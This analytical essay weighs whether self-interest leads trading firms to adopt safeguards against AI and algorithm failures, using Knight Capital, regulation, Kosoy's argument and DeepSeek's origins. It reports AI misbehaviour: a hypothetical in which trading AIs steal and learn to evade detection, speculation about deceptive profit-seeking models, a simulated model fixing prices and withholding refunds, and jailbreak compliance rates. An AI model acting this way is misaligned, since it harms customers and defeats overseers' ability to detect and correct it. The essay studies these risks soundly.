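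People in the investment business sometimes speak about extreme risks from AI. In May 2025, after hearing leading AI developers discuss the subject at a conference, the hedge fund manager Paul Tudor Jones told CNBC that AI posed an imminent threat to humanity. He was talking about advanced AI in general, so the interview is evidence that he was aware of the issue but gives no information about the safety of his firm's trading programs.

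The Chinese quantitative fund High-Flyer founded a general-AI company, DeepSeek, in 2023. In 2025, DeepSeek published safety tests of its R1 language model in Nature. The tests dealt mainly with harmful answers and attempts to get around the model's safeguards, a much narrower subject than global catastrophe. Still, a business that grew out of trading started to publish safety research once it was building general AI, which suggests that what a firm publishes depends more on the kind of system it builds than on the industry it comes from.

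One case suggests that concern about AI catastrophe, the third kind of risk, also does not ensure that a firm manages the first kind well. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote a long essay in 2024 about the dangers of superintelligence, *Situational Awareness*, and gave an investment fund the same name. Aldridge and Krawciw use the "blowup" of this $45 billion fund, which had to sell assets to reduce its borrowing, as a case study. They argue that nobody had formally reviewed the investment thesis behind its positions. People chose the fund's investments, so this was not a failure of a trading algorithm.

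It is plausible but unproven that developers of trading systems overlook the risk of global catastrophe. Tallinn had the impression in 2011 that most developers of narrow AI were unaware of such worries, and this may still be true of many people who write trading programs. Their ignorance probably does little harm if their models forecast share prices a few milliseconds ahead, since such models have no abilities that a test for biological or cyber weapons could find.

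Testing matters more when a firm connects a general language model to its accounts. The laboratory that built the model may have tested it for dangerous abilities, but it cannot test every combination of tools, permissions and borrowed money that a customer might give the model. The trading firm has to check its own combination, but most firms in the 2026 survey relied mainly on their suppliers' assurances.

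## Whether operators' own losses force safeguards

The self-interest reply is that firms will make such checks voluntarily, because they are the first to lose money when a program fails.

In a 2016 LessWrong discussion of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, the co-founder of a start-up argued that people who face large losses will let AI make recommendations but won't put it in charge. The co-founder's company had raised more than $75 million, and its investors and managers were terrified of extra risk. A restaurant whose hamburger-cooking machine breaks down can go back to paying a person $10 an hour, the co-founder said, but a company whose AI sets its strategy may lose hundreds of millions of dollars from a mistake that nobody discovers until the new product has flopped. Shareholders could then hold the directors personally responsible, and insurers could refuse to pay because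 the managers had chosen to remove themselves from the decision.

The co-founder was arguing about general AI and allowed two exceptions. Firms do hand control to narrow AI when the job is so well defined that they can measure what mistakes will cost, and they hand control to machines when the losses fall on somebody else.

Kaj Sotala, a researcher who has written about the risks of general AI, replied that algorithmic trading looked like a counterexample. Trading is a narrow task, but firms trust programs with enormous sums, and Knight Capital had lost $440 million (by its first estimate) in less than an hour. Sotala added that a firm could start an AI on minor tasks under close supervision, as it would a junior employee, and give it more responsibility as it proved reliable. Shareholders and insurers might not consider this irresponsible.

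Another commenter answered that firms watch their trading programs carefully and limit them with separate risk controls. Knight's fault had nothing to do with AI, and people can lose just as much by typing a few extra zeros. In most trading systems, the sophisticated part only predicts prices and does not represent orders or limits. Sotala pointed out that the risk controls are software too. The discussion turned to whether a program might split one forbidden order into two permitted ones, which the commenter thought staff would notice and correct.

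The commenter's description is still fair for most trading firms in 2026, and a cap on total exposure would catch the two smaller orders. But the answer holds only if the firm has put its limits in the right places and staff can work out what is happening in time. Trading also arguably fits both of the co-founder's exceptions, since it is narrow work and other people pay for some of the mistakes. So even if the original argument is right about general AI, it is little reassurance about trading algorithms.

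### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

Knight handled about 10% of trading in listed American shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives the fullest account of Knight's failure. It is a settlement order, and Knight neither admitted nor denied its findings.

The fault was in Knight's router, a program that takes an order from another part of the firm and splits it into smaller orders for the exchanges. In 2003 Knight stopped using one of the router's functions, called Power Peg, but left the code on its servers. Power Peg used a counter of the shares already traded to stop sending orders once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. If Power Peg was switched on again, it would now keep sending orders after the customer's order was complete.

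In 2012 Knight's programmers wrote new router code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors' orders, which was due to start on 1 August. They meant the new code to replace Power Peg and reused its flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to each order. A "yes" would send the order to the new scheme on a server with the new code, but would start Power Peg on a server with the old code.

Knight began installing the new code on its router's eight servers on 27 July, but a technician missed one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

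At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system at Knight started emailing a group of staff about the router, giving the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

When trading opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly and the eighth started Power Peg. Over about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

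Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that held trades the system could not match to an order. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop the router. The firm's main risk screen did not display limits or raise alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account collected positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the large one was coming from.

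Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians searched for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then started running Power Peg too.

By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had a net holding of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and a net short position of about $3.15 billion in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, or about $10 million per minute of trading. It also moved prices for everyone else, including in 37 stocks whose price changed by more than 10% while Knight made up over half of the trading.

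### Knight's rescue, and which side the case supports

The loss was less than a third of the firm's $1.5 billion of equity at the end of June (Knight Capital Group, *Form 10-Q*, 2012), but more than the $365 million it held in cash. TD Ameritrade, Scottrade and E*Trade all temporarily stopped sending it orders, according to the Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012). In a notice about the rescue, Knight Capital Group (2012) said the loss had destroyed confidence among its customers and trading partners and caused a liquidity crisis that threatened its survival.

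On 6 August a group of investors paid $400 million for preferred shares convertible into about 73% of Knight Capital Group, according to the company's *Form 8-K* (2012). A deal this large would normally have needed a shareholder vote, but a board committee skipped it because the delay could have sunk the firm. The investors paid the equivalent of $1.50 per ordinary share. That afternoon the shares were trading at $3.11, according to Arab News' *Knight Capital gets $400 million rescue*, and two large brokerages had started sending Knight orders again. Knight had turned down a $500 million loan from its rival Citadel, according to an American Bankruptcy Institute summary. It merged with another rival, Getco, the following year.

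Knight's case gives some support to the view that self-interest leads firms to adopt safeguards. Its owners lost most of their company, and taxpayers paid nothing. The firm nearly failed with about two thirds of its equity left, so a trading firm has reason to fear losses much smaller than its capital. Knight also had checks at several points before orders reached the router, and one trading group had strategies that shut down automatically if they lost too much.

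However, the missing safeguards would have cost little. The SEC concluded that having a second technician check the installation could have prevented the episode. Knight had a strong financial reason to make that check, and it had already had a warning. In October 2011, one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to generate live price quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

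Knight's compliance staff had also reviewed the firm's controls, but they mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed that these worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Fear of losses leads managers to guard against the failures they can imagine, and Knight's managers apparently had not thought of a router malfunction.

The commenter was right that Knight's program was not AI, but this does little to support the argument that self-interest makes operators adopt safeguards. Engineers can read ordinary code line by line, which they cannot usefully do with a large neural network. Knight's program was therefore the easier kind to supervise, and the firm still failed to supervise it. The case is good evidence that self-interest alone does not guarantee basic safeguards, though it cannot show how often firms neglect them.

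### Losses that fall on other people

Even a careful firm that knows the odds may choose a dangerous strategy, because it doesn't have to pay for the whole loss. Most firms have limited liability, so their owners can lose only what they put in.

Suppose the firm that runs the strategy earning $1 million on most days, with one chance in a thousand of losing $2 billion, has $400 million of capital. For the firm, the worst outcome is losing that $400 million. In millions of dollars a day, its expected result is

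(0.999 × 1) − (0.001 × 400) ≈ +0.6

and the expected result for everyone together is

(0.999 × 1) − (0.001 × 2,000) ≈ −1.0

The difference of $1.6 million a day is an externality, a cost that falls on people other than those who decided to run the risk. Here they are the firm's lenders, customers and trading partners. The firm's choice depends heavily on how much capital it has:

| Firm's capital | Firm's expected result per day | Expected result per day for others |
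|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $0.9 million gain | $1.9 million loss |
| $400 million | $0.6 million gain | $1.6 million loss |
| $999 million | Zero | $1.0 million loss |
| $2 billion | $1.0 million loss | Zero |

A firm with more than $999 million would refuse the strategy out of self-interest, so rules that make firms hold more capital also make them more careful. The $400 million firm would pass that threshold after about 600 good days if it kept all its profits, but if it paid them out to its owners, the gamble would stay attractive indefinitely.

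Trading errors have ruined firms and left others to pay. In December 2013, someone entered a wrong value in an automated options program at HanMag Securities, a small South Korean broker. Within minutes, the program lost about 46 billion won (more than $40 million). The loss exceeded the firm's capital, and a fund that included other brokers' money had to cover much of the rest.

Citigroup's error in 2022 caused a different kind of externality. The bank could easily cover its own $48 million loss, but it did not have to compensate every investor who had sold at a bad price while prices were falling, and holding more capital does not make a firm cover losses of that kind.

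But a firm can lose its reputation as well as its capital. If the $400 million firm also has a business that would bring its owners another $600 million in future profits, failure would cost them $1 billion and the strategy would no longer be worthwhile. Knight's customers left within a day, so this threat is real. It is weaker for a firm with no outside customers, and for one that is already doing badly and has little future profit to lose.

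Lenders and trading partners can also make a firm more careful. If they charged the full $1.6 million a day for the losses they might suffer, the firm would lose about $1 million a day on average and drop the strategy. But they would have to know the odds to charge that much. After four years without a loss, they might believe the disaster happens once in 100,000 days and charge only $16,000 a day. They would charge even less if they expected a government to rescue the firm, because taxpayers would then bear most of the loss.

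The expectation of a rescue weakens the incentive to adopt safeguards much more at a large bank than at a firm like Knight. Private investors rescued Knight but took nearly three quarters of it in return, so its owners still had reason to avoid another such loss. When a government protects a bank's lenders, they may stop asking what the bank's programs do.

Many proprietary trading firms belong to the people who run them, so those people bear more of the losses from their own decisions. A partner with most of their savings in the firm has a stronger reason to question a risky program than an employee whose annual bonus is at stake. But partners can misjudge the risk. The partners of the hedge fund LTCM had much of their own wealth in it, yet the fund had borrowed more than $20 for every dollar of its capital before it nearly collapsed in 1998.

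All these replies work best against dangers people already recognise. They make owners, lenders and partners less willing to accept a known risk of losing $2 billion, but they don't help anyone discover a risk missing from the records.

### How competition weakens caution

A pre-trade check takes time, and in high-frequency trading a delay of a few microseconds can decide who gets the trade. Suppose two firms compete for $100,000 of profit a day. If they are equally fast, each gets half. If only one skips a check, it gets $90,000 and the other gets $10,000. Skipping the check also creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of losing $300 million, which is an average cost of $30,000 a day. The firm's average daily result is then:

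| | Rival keeps the check | Rival skips the check |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps the check | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| Firm skips the check | $60,000 | $20,000 |

The firm makes $10,000 more by skipping the check, whatever its rival does. Its rival has the same incentive, so both skip it and earn $20,000 each, instead of the $50,000 each they would have earned if both had kept it.

Researchers at the Chicago Fed interviewed more than 30 technology suppliers, brokers, trading firms, exchanges and clearing houses, and found firms making this kind of trade-off. Most of the trading firms that built their own systems applied fewer pre-trade checks to some strategies than to others, and said they did so for speed. Some brokers advertised how quickly they could check a customer's order. A few trading firms changed old code and put it into live trading within minutes.

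The interviews also showed that some brokers relied entirely on the exchange to catch mistakes. If a trading firm, its broker and the exchange each independently catch 90% of faulty orders, one in a thousand gets through, compared with one in ten if only the exchange checks. The study's sample was small, but two thirds of the proprietary trading firms, two of the four clearing brokers and every exchange had experienced at least one out-of-control algorithm, so these were clearly not isolated incidents.

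Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubts that competition will make developers of advanced AI reckless. Shah argued in 2020 that racing a little faster would be a bad trade even for a selfish developer, because it would bring slightly more power while slightly raising the risk of human extinction. The firm in the example above would keep the check if skipping it cost more than $40,000 a day, and similarly, a developer would lose far more from extinction than it could gain from racing.

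Shah's argument is much weaker for trading, where a firm can lose no more than its capital and other people bear the remaining losses. If each failure caused by skipping the check also did $200 million of damage to others, the total cost would average $50,000 a day, but the firm would still count only its own $30,000. Shah also said that disagreement about whether the danger was real would be more worrying. A firm that has never had a serious failure may estimate the cost of skipping a check at close to zero.

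Rules can solve this problem better than appeals to caution. If every firm has to keep the check, each firm in the example earns $50,000 and none loses customers by being careful. The Chicago Fed's researchers reported that people at every level of the trading business wanted regulators to set standards and monitor whether firms followed them. That would make sense if they wanted more safeguards but would lose customers by adopting them alone.

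### Which safeguards came before the rules

If self-interest were enough, firms would have adopted the main safeguards long before any rule required them. Many did, but others left large gaps.

Pre-trade limits are the clearest case. Brokers used to let some customers send orders to an exchange under the broker's name without any check, which was called "unfiltered" or "naked" access. The practice reportedly accounted for 38% of American share trading in 2009, according to *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*, the 2010 SEC release that banned it. One broker estimated 10% to 38%. Brokers were legally responsible for these orders, yet some simply accepted their customers' assurances that controls were in place.

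The SEC illustrated the danger with a program that mistakenly sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it sends

1,000 × 120 × 300 × $20 = $720 million

of orders. Mary Schapiro, then the SEC's chair, compared unfiltered access to lending your car to a friend without a driving licence, as reported by Langton (2010), in *SEC bans ‘unfiltered’ access to markets*.

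The resulting rule, 15c3-5, requires brokers to block orders that look mistaken or exceed preset limits on credit or capital. Brokers must keep direct control of these checks, with narrow exceptions, and review them at least once a year. The chief executive must certify that the checks comply with the rule. Most of the rule took effect on 14 July 2011, but a second SEC release, also titled *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*, gave brokers until 30 November to meet the requirement on credit and capital limits.

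The rule was fully in force eight months before Knight's failure. Knight's compliance department had concluded that the firm complied, and the chief executive had signed a certificate in March 2012. Because of a drafting mistake that the chief executive did not notice, the certificate stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply. Knight paid $12 million in the SEC's first case under the rule (SEC 2013).

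That penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost from the failure, so it can hardly have added much to the firm's reasons to be careful. Citigroup's fines for its 2022 error were larger than its trading loss. Fines are most useful in cases like Citigroup's, where the firm's own loss is small compared with the harm it may do to others.

Firms and regulators were slower to adopt kill switches. The Chicago Fed recommended them to the SEC in a letter dated 25 March 2010, six weeks before the flash crash. In October 2012 the SEC was still preparing to discuss whether to require them, according to *Insight* (2012), a Reuters report. Some firms and exchanges already had them, but Knight had none that could stop its router automatically. FINRA, American brokers' self-regulatory body, recommended kill switches in its 2015 guidance on trading algorithms. The American futures regulator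 proposed requiring them that year but withdrew the plan in 2020.

The EU's rules are more specific. A technical standard under MiFID II, its main law on financial markets, has applied to algorithmic trading since January 2018. Among other things, investment firms must:

- test new algorithms away from live markets and introduce them with cautious limits
- test whether their systems can handle twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months
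- cap the price, value and size of orders and the number of messages
- stop a strategy after a set number of repeated trades until a member of staff restarts it
- monitor trading as it happens, with alerts within five seconds
- be able to cancel all their open orders immediately

The limit on repeated trades addresses almost exactly the kind of failure Power Peg caused, though each firm sets its own limit. The volume test is weaker, because the worst day in a market with fat tails can be far more than twice as busy as the previous record.

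| Safeguard | Use before it was compulsory | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limits | Widespread, with large gaps | Compulsory for brokers with market access since 2011 | Compulsory since 2018 |
| Kill switch | Some firms and exchanges | Recommended to brokers in 2015 | Compulsory since 2018 |
| Testing before use | From thorough to almost none | Few detailed requirements; the SEC treats careless installation as a breach of Rule 15c3-5 | Compulsory since 2018 |

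The EU dates are for its common standard. The EU's markets regulator had issued guidelines on the same safeguards in 2012, and some countries had passed their own laws. Firms had often developed these controls before regulators required them, and the rules mostly made the practice of careful firms a minimum for the others. The Chicago Fed noted that industry groups had published good recommendations on risk controls, but that many firms did not follow all of them.

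The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds few requirements for most trading programs. Its list of high-risk uses includes judging a person's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance, but not algorithmic trading. Companies that build general-purpose models have duties under the Act, and those with the most powerful models must assess and reduce systemic risks. A trading firm that connects such a model to its accounts must still meet the same MiFID II standard that applies to simple rule-based programs.

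### Learning from small failures

In a more hopeful version of the self-interest reply, firms will fix problems before they become large, because even small problems cost them money. Firms then don't need to foresee every danger. Shah makes this case for AI in general. He argues that developers will see problems in advance and solve them, because nobody wants to build an AI that doesn't do what people intend.

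One commenter objected that machine-learning researchers tend to try random fixes until something appears to work, then move on. Shah agreed that this often happens, but said it happens only where the results don't immediately matter. Shah wanted to see examples of such a fix causing real harm.

Two cases from trading come close, although neither involved machine learning. The results mattered a great deal to both firms. One firm, in the Chicago Fed's study, had an out-of-control algorithm and responded by adding more pre-trade checks. It then had a second one because someone introduced a new bug while fixing the code that caused the first. The other firm, Knight, also responded too narrowly to its $7.5 million loss in 2011, and its next major error cost about 61 times as much.

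Other firms have learned more from failures. The FCA found adequate pre-trade controls at all ten trading firms in its 2025 review, which would have been surprising in 2012. Better rules are probably much of the reason, but Knight's near-collapse also gave risk managers a strong example to use in persuading reluctant colleagues.

Karnofsky has described how this kind of learning could go wrong with more capable systems. In 2011, Karnofsky expected people to connect software to the world only once they were very confident that it was safe. Karnofsky's 2023 *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, published on Cold Takes, is more pessimistic. In its imagined future, companies tell AI systems to find profitable trading strategies, and some of the systems break into bank accounts and steal money. The companies train them not to, and the number of known thefts falls. People who want to build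 more powerful systems cite the drop as evidence that the training worked, though it may only have taught the systems to steal when nobody will catch them.

This scenario involves AI far more capable than a price predictor, but a simpler version could happen much sooner. If a firm retrains a program whenever its surveillance staff catch it misleading other traders, the program may end up misleading them in ways the staff don't recognise. The firm would see fewer alerts and steady profits, so it would have no losses to prompt it to look further.

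Learning also depends on small failures coming first. If the size of losses follows a power law with an exponent of 3, losses above a given size are 1,000 times as common as losses above ten times that size, so a firm will usually have plenty of minor failures to learn from before a major one. With the hidden $2 billion loss, the firm has no earlier failures to learn from, because the first one ruins it.

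Even then, other firms can study what happened, as they did after Knight, if enough of the market survives for them to keep trading. It probably would if the $400 million firm failed alone. That is less certain if fifty firms had selected similar strategies from the same data, because they could all fail for the first time on the same day.

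## Whether the danger is many generations away

The critic's other standard reply is that even a day like that would fall short of a global catastrophe. On this view, today's trading programs cannot cause an existential catastrophe, and their successors will not be able to for many generations of technology.

The claim about today is easy to accept for the price predictors and execution algorithms that do most automated trading. A program that can only place, amend or cancel orders cannot build a weapon or take over a government. It could contribute to a permanent collapse only through the long chain of other disasters described earlier.

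The claim about the future is harder to judge because "successor" is ambiguous. A price predictor's successor could be a better price predictor, or it could be whatever the firm uses next for the same job, including a general language model that another company built. Nobody could predict the second kind of successor just by studying how price predictors improve.

### How long a generation is

People who say "many generations" rarely say how long a generation lasts. If "many" means ten, the answer could be less than a year or more than two centuries:

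| One generation | Typical length | Ten generations |
|---|---|---|
| A retrained price model | One month, if the firm retrains monthly | 10 months |
| A new design of AI chip | About two years (Nvidia's A100, H100 and Blackwell) | About 20 years |
| A new whole-numbered GPT model | Two years on average (GPT-3 in 2020, GPT-6 in 2026) | About 20 years |
| A human generation | About 25 years | About 250 years |

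None of these is a measure of what a system can do. A price model retrained ten times may be no more capable than before, while a single new language model may do work that the last one could not. Karnofsky identified part of this problem in 2011, when he distinguished distance in technology from distance in time.

The Remote Labor Index is a better measure because it tests ability directly. Introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, it gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). If a generation is a doubling of the success rate, four generations passed in about thirteen months.

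That pace cannot continue on this index, since fewer than two more doublings would take the score to 100%. The index also doesn't measure danger. In the discussion of *Broad Timelines*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant warned that badly chosen milestones become much less useful as they get close. The reply was that no precise definition serves the real purpose, which is to know how long people have to finish their protective work. For trading, this means estimating how soon a firm could use a system that can do serious damage outside the market.

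### Kosoy's six considerations

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, argued in 2018 that such a system might come from trading itself. Kosoy was looking for an example of AI risk more realistic than the paperclip maximiser, and gave six reasons for choosing algorithmic trading:

1. Trading is lucrative, so firms have a strong incentive to use AI for it.
2. One trader's gain is partly another's loss. This drives firms into a race in which no algorithm is ever "good enough", because a rival's may be better.
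3. Even without rivals, there is no natural stopping point. A firm can always want more money, and if it wanted only some enormous sum, a system able to earn it would already be powerful enough to change the course of history.
4. A trading system would benefit from a detailed model of the human world, including psychology, economics and technology, and from understanding how to control it. A system would need the same abilities to take over.
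5. Trading programs make money long before they come close to general AI. A firm could therefore scale one up gradually until it exceeded human intelligence, without ever planning to.
6. The goal is exceptionally simple, such as the amount of money in a bank account. Plain reinforcement learning might be enough to pursue it, so developers could do without the safety methods that other uses of AI would require.

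Kosoy argued that trading gives firms reasons to keep improving their programs and few reasons to stop before the programs become dangerous. Kosoy did not claim that the programs of 2018 were dangerous.

### What better predictions are worth

The incentive and the race are both real, and a simple calculation shows how strong they can be. Suppose that some shares are about to rise by 2%. Half of one firm's picks are such shares and the other half don't move, so its picks rise by 1% on average. If buying €Q million of a share raises the average price paid by 0.1% × √Q, the firm's expected profit on each pick is

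Q × (1% − 0.1% × √Q)

The firm's best option is to buy about €44 million, for an expected profit of about €150,000. A rival whose picks are all correct would buy about €178 million and make about €1.2 million. Doubling the average gain multiplies the profit by eight because the better firm can also profitably buy four times as much.

However, even a perfect forecast of this rise could earn at most €1.2 million. A program could earn more only by making the price rise further, as the simulated programs that planned bubbles did. Kosoy is right that firms always want more money, but they cannot make an unlimited amount by prediction alone.

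Real funds run into this limit. Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund, probably the most successful quantitative fund ever, closed to outside investors in 1993. It has regularly paid out profits to stay at around $10 billion, because its strategies can use only so much capital.

A commenter on Kosoy's post objected that trading is not the best way to make money with a very powerful AI. The commenter argued that the most lucrative option is to start a company with a world-changing product, which a trading program cannot do unless its model of the world is so detailed that it could communicate with people by manipulating share prices.

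Later evidence supports this objection. Jane Street, one of the world's most profitable trading firms, had net trading revenue of about $20.5 billion in 2024. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd calculated that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a combined $100 billion in annualised revenue by July. AI companies spend much of their revenue on computing, so the gap in profits is smaller or may not exist. But the figures leave little doubt that selling general AI attracts at least as much money and talent as using narrow AI to trade.

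### Speed limits and Kosoy's reply

The same commenter doubted that high-frequency trading would use large models soon, because its programs have to react so quickly. Take a language model with 100 billion learned weights, each stored in one byte, on a chip that can read 4 trillion bytes a second. To produce each word or part of a word, the chip has to read all the weights, which takes

100 billion / 4 trillion = 0.025 seconds

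or 25 milliseconds. A trading program that reacts in 5 microseconds could act 5,000 times in that interval. Splitting the model across eight chips would cut the delay to about 3 milliseconds at best, which is still some 600 times too slow.

Kosoy replied that the large model doesn't have to place the orders. It could run slowly in the background, adjusting the settings of a fast, simple program and eventually designing new programs from scratch. This is a good answer, and it fits Breeden's observation that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for research and other lower-risk work. The need for speed limits which program can react to the order book, but not how intelligent the system that designed it can be.

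Large models have time to reason in slower trading, but the commenter pointed out that they compete there with people who are unusually good at predicting the future. The language-model agents that traded cryptocurrency early this year mostly lost money, which supports this point, although some of their competitors had little expertise.

### Why prices did not produce general AI

Kosoy's fourth consideration is the most important, because it explains how a narrow system might become general. A perfect trader would need to understand wars, fashions and scientific discoveries. But a program can learn only what its data and rewards allow, and prices are a poor source for learning about such things.

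One problem is that daily returns provide too little data. Twenty years of daily returns for 5,000 shares come to about 25 million numbers. DeepSeek trained its V3 language model, released in 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), about 600,000 times as many. Firms can collect far more data by recording every order, but most of it concerns the next few seconds of trading and contains little information about the rest of the world.

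Prices are also extremely noisy, and they change when people trade on their predictions. If many traders discover that a share rises on Fridays, they buy on Thursday and the pattern disappears, whereas English grammar doesn't change because a model has learned it. Text also contains explanations, arguments and instructions, while a share price is a single number that combines thousands of causes without showing what they are.

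General AI advanced mainly through language models. Kosoy's idea of gradual, unplanned scaling was partly right about these models. As they grew, they learned to do arithmetic and write code without anyone specifically training them to. But the leading developers were deliberately trying to build general AI. Price predictors have also grown over the years, without gaining abilities beyond predicting prices.

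The simplicity of the goal has proved less of an advantage than Kosoy expected. Profit is easy to define but slow to learn from. Take the sound strategy from the earlier example, which makes $0.5 million a day on average with a standard deviation of $5 million. Its average profit is two standard errors above zero only after

(2 × 5 / 0.5)² = 400 days

of trading, or about nineteen months. A computer can check the answer to a mathematics problem immediately. DeepSeek used this in 2025 to train R1-Zero, an early version of its R1 reasoning model, by rewarding mainly correct answers to problems in mathematics and programming. Very simple rewards can produce impressive abilities, as Kosoy thought, but here they did so in a model that had already learned from trillions of words.

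Kosoy's point about missing safety methods is more persuasive. The simulated programs that learned to collude had profit as their only goal, and they could make money without anyone deciding how they should treat people. A trading firm adds limits on orders and losses, but these don't keep the program from harming others within the limits.

Another commenter suggested that a system might grow dangerous without becoming intelligent, by paying people to do its thinking. The example was Bitcoin, whose rules reward "miners" for running computers that secure the network. To earn these rewards, people have designed better chips and built power-hungry data centres. Somebody asked whether the fixed supply of bitcoins prevents endless growth. The reward for each block of transactions has halved four times, from 50 bitcoins to 3.125, but the price of a bitcoin rose so much that miners kept expanding.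 Bitcoin shows that a simple program can direct a great deal of human effort, but that the effort stops when people no longer find it worth the money.

### Whether profits would ever give a warning

Two years after Kosoy's post, a similar dispute arose over transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. *Forecasting transformative AI timelines using biological anchors* (Shah, 2020) discussed a report on when such AI might arrive. Shah wrote that a company would have to make its model aligned, robust and reliable to get economic value from it.

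A reader disagreed, arguing that in some businesses the training signal closely matches what the company wants, such as time spent on a social media platform or an algorithmic trading company's net income. If the company also limits its possible losses, an unreliable model can still be valuable. The model might even be deceptive, pursuing profit only because that serves some other goal for now.

Shah replied that simple statistical models had obviously been valuable, and that calling one "aligned" was hardly meaningful. The remark was about transformative AI, where the possible losses are almost certainly not limited.

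The reader answered that a trading firm might build transformative AI. The firm could limit ordinary losses by letting the system control only a small part of its fund. It would lose everything in an existential catastrophe, but there might be no trading losses beforehand to warn of one.

An invented firm makes the argument clearer. It lets an AI system trade €50 million of a €1 billion fund. The system makes €12 million in a good year, and there is a 10% chance each year that it loses the whole €50 million instead. The firm's full calculation should be

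(0.9 × 12) − (0.1 × 50) − (chance of catastrophe × cost of catastrophe)

The first two terms add up to a profit of €5.8 million, and after enough years the firm can estimate them from its records. The records contain no evidence of the last term until the catastrophe happens. If a more capable system makes €15 million in a good year, the firm's records give it a reason to upgrade, even if the upgrade makes a catastrophe more likely. Limited liability has a similar effect on ordinary losses, but a catastrophe would also harm the owners, so they would want to stop if they knew the danger.

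Shah predicted that this would not happen, because he could not see how an algorithmic trading system would change the world as much as the industrial revolution had. He could imagine a nearly all-knowing trading system reshaping the world while its developers thought their losses were limited, but that would require an extreme kind of superintelligence and developers who were badly wrong about what they had built. He thought each of these was unlikely.

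The reader then made the claim conditional. If a trading company had the lead in AI, further research without regard to safety might never look unprofitable before a catastrophe, whatever the researchers believed.

Events have so far supported Shah on where powerful AI would come from. No trading company leads in AI, and no trading system has had an effect close to the industrial revolution's. But the reader's conditional claim is still a good one, and it applies to any company that judges a system by its profits. In the simulated vending-machine business, Claude Opus 4.6 made money by fixing prices and not paying refunds. People who read the model's messages could see this misconduct, which would have looked like good performance in the accounts.

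A cap on the money a system controls limits the damage from a program that can only trade. But a general agent with a €50,000 account and an internet connection can also send emails, run code and contact people, and the firm's loss limit doesn't cover the damage it could do that way.

### From High-Flyer to DeepSeek

One trading business, High-Flyer, has become a leading developer of general AI. Liang Wenfeng founded the Hangzhou quantitative fund with university friends in the mid-2010s. It began trading with a deep-learning model in October 2016, and within about a year nearly all its strategies used AI. By 2021 it was managing more than 100 billion yuan (about $15 billion), but it apologised to its investors after heavy losses late that year.

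High-Flyer built a cluster of about 1,100 graphics chips for its research, then spent around 1 billion yuan on a second with about 10,000 Nvidia A100s. It bought the A100s before the United States restricted their sale to China in October 2022. In 2023 it set up DeepSeek as a separate company to work on general AI. Liang told the Chinese business publication 36Kr that the new company's language models had no direct connection with quantitative trading or finance.

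Liang ran both High-Flyer and the laboratory. High-Flyer's trading funded the laboratory, which mattered because outside investors had shown little interest in a venture with no plan for quick profits. High-Flyer also gave the laboratory its chips, software for training models on thousands of chips at once, and some of the engineers who had built these systems.

DeepSeek trained its language models on text and code rather than enlarging the trading models. It hired many recent graduates with no background in finance and later used newer chips, training V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s.

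This history partly supports Kosoy. Trading profits did pay for powerful AI, and the race between funds gave High-Flyer a reason to buy the chips. But people deliberately chose to move from narrow to general AI, and they started again with different data and a different goal. In January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, a language model that did no trading, investors worried that AI might need fewer expensive chips than they had thought, and Nvidia lost about $589 billion of its market value in a day. That may be the fund's largest known effect on markets.

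DeepSeek has published fairly little on safety for a company with such capable models. In a 2025 Nature paper, it rated R1's own safety as moderate, roughly level with that of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and better when a separate system filters requests and answers. Because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, anyone can run them without that filter. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in September 2025 that an updated version of R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick, compared with 8% for the American models it tested.

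DeepSeek also joined 16 other Chinese companies in signing safety commitments in December 2024, including one to test models before release. It still publishes much less about safety than Anthropic or OpenAI. Experience of guarding a fund against trading losses evidently did not lead DeepSeek to publish a detailed policy on catastrophic AI risk.

### The record of forecasts

If the danger comes from general systems, the critic's claim depends on how quickly they improve. In the report that Shah discussed in 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used the human brain as a guide to estimate how much computing it would take to train a transformative system. Cotra then estimated when somebody would be able and willing to pay for it. According to *Biological Anchors*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the report gave a 10% chance of such a system by 2031,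 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

Small changes in the assumptions can move such a forecast by decades. Suppose a system needs 10,000 times as much computing as anyone can now afford. If the price of computing halves every 2.5 years and the largest budget doubles every two years, the amount of computing that budget can buy doubles about every 1.1 years. It takes just over 13 doublings to reach 10,000, so the system becomes affordable in about 15 years. If the budget doubles every six months instead, that happens in less than six years.

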